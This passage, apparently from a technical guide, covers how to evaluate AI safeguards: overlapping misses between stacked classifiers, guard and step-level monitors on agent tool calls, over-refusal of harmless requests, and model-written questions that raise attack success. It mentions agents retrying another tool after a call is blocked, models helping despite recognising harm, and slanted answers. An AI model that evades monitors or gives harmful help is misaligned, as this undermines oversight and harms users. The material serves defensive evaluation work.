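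Reading more tokens also doesn't always help much. In the study of softened wording, the attention probe, which could use the whole prompt, caught 22% of the requests the model answered, compared with 21% for the last-token probe. Earlier tokens help when a template surrounds a plainly worded request, but they may contain no strong signal either when the request itself is indirect.

### How much a second safeguard adds

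The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that 1,000 harmful tool calls reach two classifiers, each of which misses 10% when tested alone. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90 of the 100 calls that the first misses, and ten get through. But if the second misses half of the calls that the first misses, 50 get through:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

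$$\text{independent: } 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01 \qquad \text{overlapping: } 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

The second classifier catches 90% of harmful calls overall, but only half of those the first safeguard misses. Its value as a second safeguard depends on the rate for those missed calls, but a published accuracy figure gives the overall rate.

Measurements from October 2026 come close to these invented numbers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran several safeguards on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, about six actions would have got past both, but 29 did. A set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action missed 13.4% on their own. Seven actions got past both the rules and one judge, about as many as expected if their errors were independent.

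The rules had an advantage because their developers had tuned them on some of the test actions and patched them after failures on others. The rules missed 52.9% of a group of actions from outside that process. In a separate third-party collection, every safeguard missed most cases, and the errors of the rules and the judges overlapped more. Yang's tests also did not include an attacker who adapts to the safeguards, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

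Improving a safeguard's own score may not improve the results of combining it with other safeguards. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting actions the rules referred to a person as misses). But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

In the wording study, too, 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The best pair reduced the number of softened requests that got through from 153 to 108, but raised false alarms from 1% to 1.8%. gpt-oss-safeguard alone let 116 through when loosened to the same false alarm rate, so adding the second monitor stopped only eight more requests.

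A developer adding a second safeguard should therefore choose one that works differently from the first. For example, if the first is a language model that judges intent, the second could be a set of fixed limits on what a tool may do. With little extra work, the developer can test both on the same labelled requests and count the harmful ones that get past both.

### Conversation guards on tool calls

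Most guard models were trained to judge sentences, but the harm in a tool call may be in a recipient's address or a value copied from an earlier result. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards can judge such calls. The researchers took records of harmless tasks that agents had completed, changed one step in each to introduce a risk, and cut the record off at that step. They used code to make the structural changes, so they knew exactly where each risk was.

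The table gives the results, in per cent, of a yes-or-no test of three guard models and three general models. The test covers 12 kinds of risk, with about 90 records of each. The middle column averages the published rates for the 12 kinds.

| Model | Unsafe records flagged | Harmless records passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama guard, 8B | 13.6 | 97.5 |
| Granite guard, 8B | 7.1 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3 guard, 8B | 3.9 | 98.8 |
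| gpt-oss-120b | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.1 | 17.1 |

Chen, Huang and colleagues report higher overall rates for the open guards, at 11–19%, but these don't match the category rates they report. On either calculation, the guards flagged few records. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, flagged most of the harmless ones.

The 12 risks include errors that conversation guards were not designed to find, such as an invented tool name or an outdated interface. The low averages therefore reflect a different task as well as a different format. Even so, the Llama guard flagged every record for one kind of risk, and no more than 35% of the records for any other.

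Across models, scores had a correlation of 0.79 with performance on a structured-data benchmark and almost none with resistance to jailbreaks. A guard's score on chat jailbreaks is therefore a poor reason to trust it with tool calls, though the correlation doesn't prove that reading the format is the bottleneck.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. Qwen3 14B passed only 14.5% of harmless records when asked for a yes or no. When asked to choose among broad kinds of risk, it passed 84.0% of harmless records and classified about 83% of unsafe ones correctly. Gemini 3 Flash hardly improved on harmless records with the same change, reaching 42.2%.

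*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used complete records, averaging nine turns, and found a similar weakness. Llama Guard 3 caught 3.8% of the 497 unsafe records, Qwen3Guard caught 0.4%, and the newer Llama Guard 4 caught 30.9%. GPT-5.4 caught 87.1%, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 40% of the safe records.

### Monitors trained on sequences of actions

Some newer monitors are trained on records of agents at work. One of them, AgentDoG, caught 88.9% of the unsafe records in *ATBench*, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 61% of the safe ones. Its F1 of 71.1% is only 4.7 points higher than the 66.4% a monitor would score by flagging every record.

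AgentDoG judges the run as a whole. To prevent harm, a monitor has to judge each action before the agent takes it, as the guards in *ToolSafe* and *StepGuard* (2026) do. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) also trained a monitor on when to intervene. In each unsafe run, they marked the first visible sign of risk, the action that breaks the policy, and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm.

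At every step the monitor can continue, ask a question or stop. Before any sign of risk, continuing earns +1 and the other choices earn −1. Between the first sign and the violation, asking earns +1, stopping earns +0.5 and continuing earns −1. At the last step where the harm can still be prevented, only stopping earns a positive score. Safe steps far outnumber those that call for intervention, so the training gives the two groups equal total weight.

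Monitors were compared on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. An unsafe run counts as missed if the monitor doesn't intervene in time, and a safe run counts as interrupted if the monitor intervenes at any step.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 75.6% | 48.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 47.0% | 80.9% |
| TS-Guard, from *ToolSafe* | 39.4% | 75.8% |
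| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| StepSafe 4B | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe 8B | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |

StepSafe 4B interrupts about as many safe runs as Llama Guard 3 but misses far fewer unsafe ones. It closes about two-thirds of the gap between Llama Guard 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in unsafe runs missed. The 8B version misses about as many unsafe runs as Claude Sonnet 5 but interrupts twice as many safe ones. AgentDoG misses few unsafe runs because it flags most runs, both safe and unsafe.

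Llama Guard 3 does better here than in *ATBench* because some of the other benchmarks suit it much better. On the *ATBench* runs alone, Gu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and AgentDoG performed at about chance, while StepSafe did clearly better.

StepSafe also learned to distinguish safe from unsafe runs of the same task. Given 327 pairs with one run of each kind, the 4B version judged both runs correctly in 75.5% of pairs, compared with 36.4% for the model it started from. It flagged both runs in another 16.5%.

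Even the best open monitors in this comparison interrupt at least a fifth of safe runs, which is too many for most applications if every interruption blocks the task. Asking the user would disrupt the task less than stopping it, provided the user can tell whether the action is safe. StepSafe writes out its reasoning before each verdict, which delays every step.

All these results come from recorded runs, in which the agent can't react to the monitor. A live agent may try another tool after a call is blocked, as some models did in Cartagena and Teixeira's preliminary observations. The monitor then has to detect the same harm in a different tool call.

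## Checking that a repair works and does not block harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when their first fine-tuning run taught Llama to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too. The acceptance test, the set of checks a repaired system must pass before release, therefore needs to include harmless requests and more than one format.

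### The acceptance test

The test covers the repaired format, at least one format the developer left out of the repair, ordinary conversation, and the system's normal work. The first three need both harmful and harmless requests, all new to the model. The test includes ordinary conversation because fine-tuning for a format can weaken refusals there.

The developer should test the whole system with the same system prompt, schema enforcement and classifiers that users will encounter, and should run the same tests on the unrepaired version. A harmless request counts as completed only if the software that reads the output receives usable data. If the model can use tools, the test should count attempted calls as well as final messages. Setting the pass marks before seeing any results helps the developer avoid choosing marks that the repair happens to meet.

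All the figures in this table are invented. The developer has repaired a form and left tool calls out of the training.

| Measure (invented) | Pass mark | Unrepaired | Refuses everything | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, form | 95% | 12% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmful requests refused, tool calls | 90% | 20% | 100% | 71% |
| Harmful requests refused, chat | 93% | 94% | 100% | 95% |
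| Harmless requests completed, form | 95% | 98% | 0% | 96% |
| Harmless requests completed, tool calls | 95% | 97% | 0% | 96% |
| Harmless requests completed, chat | 95% | 97% | 0% | 96% |
| Ordinary forms filled in correctly | 90% | 93% | 0% | 92% |

The model that refuses everything looks better than the targeted repair if you compare only the first three rows, but the other four show that it is useless. The targeted repair fails on tool calls, so the developer could release it for the form alone, or train on tool calls and rerun the whole test.

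Real models can differ in this way too. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, compared two ways of training a Qwen model to handle pictures and prompts that are dangerous only together, such as a photo of a fire and a request for the warmest place to put one's hands. Fine-tuning on 1,400 examples, half of them harmless, produced safe answers 69.5% of the time, compared with 61.1% for a much larger reinforcement learning process. The models differed far more on harmless requests, of which the fine-tuned model refused 7.0% and the other refused 42.3%. The researchers counted these refusals with a keyword search, so the figures are approximate, but keyword errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.

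### Harmless requests in tests of encoded prompts

Researchers often test refusal training by disguising characters in harmful requests and counting how many the model still refuses. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, from September 2026, added the harmless requests that such tests usually omit. Four open models received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, first in plain text and then with some letters replaced by lookalikes. The table gives the percentage refused. The harm gap is again the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

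| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, lookalike | Harmless, lookalike | Harm gap, lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

Llama is the safest model when judged only on harmful lookalike requests, with the other three almost level, but it comes last on the harm gap, where Qwen comes first. Under the disguise, Mistral started refusing most harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Its refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, which on its own would misleadingly suggest that the disguise had made it safer.

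The four models' refusal rates for harmful lookalike requests were within 8 percentage points of each other. The researchers estimated by simulation that four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points. Their refusal rates for harmless requests spanned 69 points, far more than chance would produce.

The disguised requests came with a sentence announcing the encoding, so to help locate the cause, the researchers added a third condition that put this sentence in front of undisguised text. With the sentence alone, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen's rose from 11% to 12%. Qwen's reached 33% only when the letters were changed as well. A developer can test a form the same way by placing harmless requests under the form's instructions before adding the schema. If refusals rise at that point, the instructions are the part to rewrite.

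Testing harmless requests can also show an improvement that testing only harmful ones would miss. Tülu's developers published versions of the model from successive stages of its post-training. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of harmful lookalike requests went from 99% to 94%, a change that could be chance ($p$ = 0.06). Refusals of harmless ones fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap grew by 26 points, with a 95% interval of 14 to 38. The gap in plain text grew by almost the same amount, from 55 to 80 points, so the disguise still reduced the gap by about as much as before.

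These results come from four small models and mainly one disguise. With a second disguise, Llama's harm gap was 18 points instead of zero, although the three models that could read the second disguise still ranked in the same order. The researchers take no position on whether refusing all disguised text is wrong, since few legitimate users send it. That reasoning wouldn't justify refusing everything sent in an ordinary business form, where most users are legitimate.

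Few earlier studies could have noticed the problem. The researchers found only one paper, out of eleven on attacks that transform a prompt, that measured how often models wrongly refused harmless text in the transformed form. Wei and colleagues ran a more limited test in 2023, sending a single harmless prompt with each attack.

### Questions written by other models

A model can do well on questions written by people and badly on questions from other sources. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-5 gave harmful help with at most 4.3% of the human-written questions, in either language and any of the seven formats. On 300 Chinese questions that GPT-5 had written, the rate reached 82.7%. The table gives each model's highest attack success rate (ASR, in per cent) in any format, for Chinese questions from four sources.

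| Model tested | Written by people | By Gemini 2.5 Flash | By Qwen3-Max | By GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7 | 12.0 | 49.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.7 | 57.0 | 95.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.0 | 85.7 | 99.3 | 100.0 |

When the questions that GPT-5 wrote appeared without options, GPT-5 and Claude each gave harmful help with only 5.3% of them. Listing the options, with no instruction to choose, raised the rate to 59.7% for GPT-5 and 91.3% for Claude. GPT-5 probably doesn't fail because the questions resemble its own writing, since Claude wrote none of them and did even worse.

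The pattern fits the idea that stronger models write harder questions, closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless, but Chen and colleagues note that the questions' wording and directness may also contribute. They treat the result as evidence that safety depends on the kind of question, and make no claim about what happens inside the models.

The scoring may add to the effect. An answer counts as harmful if it prefers or justifies a harmful option, but such an answer to a borderline question may be of little use to anyone. One published GPT-5 failure, with its details removed, seems to be about how to avoid giving a participant a promised reward, which is dishonest but far less serious than violence. Chen and colleagues didn't apply their stricter measure, severe ASR, to the machine-written questions, so the 82.7% can't be split into serious and minor failures.

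For an acceptance test, the developer should have at least two models write questions, preferably models that did not write the training data. People then need to check that each question is harmful and pair it with a similar harmless one. The developer should keep the results separate from those for human-written questions, because an average would hide differences as large as GPT-5's 1.7% on one set and 82.7% on the other.

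### Scoring recognition and refusal separately

A model may refuse because it recognises the harm or because the request looks unusual. A blind refusal, made without recognising the harm, passes an ordinary test, but the model may stop refusing when the same harm appears in a more familiar form. The opposite failure is informed compliance, in which the model recognises the harm and helps anyway. Lee and colleagues found that recognition and refusal can be separate inside a model. The best of their nine methods identified dangerous combinations of picture and prompt almost perfectly from the model's activations, but suppressing the signals they had found either didn't stop the refusals or made the answers incoherent.

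Another 2026 paper, *Safety for Whom?*, scores recognition and refusal separately in assistants of the kind built into smart glasses. Its benchmark has 2,902 harmful requests, each with a short video from the user's point of view. The researchers record whether the model refuses or otherwise withholds harmful help. They also ask the model what the user wants to do and whether it could cause harm, and if so to whom, how and with what result. A judge model compares these replies with reference answers and gives up to five points for the description of the harm. The model counts as understanding the request if it names the right action and scores at least three.

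Across ten models, the refusal rate was 50.2% for requests that the model had understood and 24.4% for the rest. The models therefore still helped with about half of the requests whose harm they could describe. The three-point cut-off for understanding best matched human judgements on 225 answers. A model that scored two points had still understood something, so some refusals in the 24.4% were made with partial understanding.

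Tests of whether a model recognizes harm also need harmless controls. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, on tasks where a fact about a person on one screen makes an action on another screen harmful. Each task had a harmless twin. When asked whether to proceed or stop, agents without a reasoning stage chose to stop on 62–73% of the harmful tasks and 38–44% of the harmless twins. The first figure alone would therefore overstate how well the agents recognized harm.

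An agent that recognises harm when asked may also fail to recognise it during the task. In 98.8% of the harmful runs without reasoning, the agent never mentioned the relevant fact before confirming the action. Some agents with reasoning connected the fact to the harm and confirmed anyway. Asking the agent the question just before it acted lowered harmful confirmations by only 5.3 points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it.

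A developer can add both scores to the acceptance test by asking the recognition questions in a separate conversation, where they can't affect the response being tested. If a repair raises refusals but the model still can't describe what is harmful about the requests, the model may have learned to refuse requests with a certain layout or a few particular words. If the model can describe the harm but still helps, more examples explaining that harm probably won't fix the problem.

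### Slanted answers that a refusal count misses

A model can also stop refusing and give a slanted answer instead, as the newer Qwen models seemed to do in Frank's test of political censorship. Frank calls such slant "narrative steering". A judge model scored each answer that wasn't a refusal from 1 (neutral) to 5 (fully follows the government's line).

| Model | Released | Questions refused | Average steering score |
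|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6.2%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

On matched questions about Western events, the models scored about 1, so the slant was specific to the sensitive topics.

The evidence is weak for Frank's claim that steering has replaced refusal in this model family. With 16 questions per model, a fall from four refusals to none could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives $p$ ≈ 0.10). The steering score was already 4.33 in the oldest model, which refused only one question, so steering didn't begin when refusals stopped. The judge's steering scores may also be too high. In a related task, it labelled 43 answers as politically evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14.

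The evidence that slanted answers exist is stronger than the evidence for the trend. People read 32 Chinese-language answers from Qwen2.5 and found government framing in 94% of them, and a second rater mostly agreed with that label. But they rated 88% of the answers from GLM-4, another Chinese model, as accurate.

The same check matters after any repair that replaces refusals with limited answers. The developer can compare the answers with a list of agreed facts and ask the model matching questions on a neutral subject. If the model is filling in a form, the equivalent problem would be marking a request "completed" while entering misleading values.

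### What zero failures in 60 trials can rule out

Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama gave no harmful answers to 60 held-out questions. If a model's true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

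Sixty trials without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence. (The Wilson interval given earlier reached 6% because it allows for error in both directions.) Much lower rates remain possible, as this table shows.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 60 trials | Chance of no failures in 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.2% |
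| 5% | 4.6% | below 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.2% | below 0.1% |

A model that fails once in a hundred requests would pass the 60-question test more often than not. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate.

The same limit applies to over-refusal. The fine-tuned Llama refused none of 60 harmless questions, which is compatible with a true refusal rate of almost 5%. At that rate, an application that handles 10,000 harmless requests a day would refuse nearly 500 of them.

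The calculation assumes 60 different requests drawn from the kind the system will face. Ten attempts at each of six requests would give much less information, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Clean results on human-written questions, however many, would not have predicted how GPT-5 did on its own.

### Errors by the judge and differences between runs

When failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose that a repaired model refuses 1% of harmless requests, and that the judge misses 5% of refusals and wrongly labels 4% of ordinary answers as refusals. The test will report

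$$0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.04 \approx 0.049,$$

or nearly 5%, most of it judge error. These rates are invented but realistic. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the refusal judge made each kind of error about 4–5% of the time, as measured against labels from two other models.

A second judge in that study, meant to detect successful jailbreaks, was far worse. It flagged 61–70% of the answers to harmless requests that contained no jailbreak. In effect it detected whether the model had helped at all, and the researchers discarded its results. A developer can catch this fault by first running the judge on harmless answers.

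The refusal judge had instructions to count as a refusal any answer that merely repeated the request, so a model that copied out disguised text without engaging with it looked safe. The researchers recalculated each harm gap without these copied answers and withheld any result that changed too much. Four of the nine results from the disguised tests of Tülu's training stages failed this check, but the lookalike results reported above passed.

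Rerunning a test can change the result even with random sampling turned off. When the researchers reran the same models, only 12–58% of the answers were identical, and 1.0–4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. The harm gap moved by 1 to 6 points. With 100 requests of each kind, they consider differences below about 15 points indistinguishable from noise. A developer who sees a 5-point gain after a repair would therefore need to test more requests before calling it an improvement.

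An automatic judge validated on the original model may also not have been tested on the mixed answers that a repaired model can produce, such as a refusal followed by partial help. These answers matter most when checking a repair. If there are only 60 answers, a person can read them all. If there are thousands, the developer can read every answer that the judge marks as a failure and a random sample of the rest, including some from each format.
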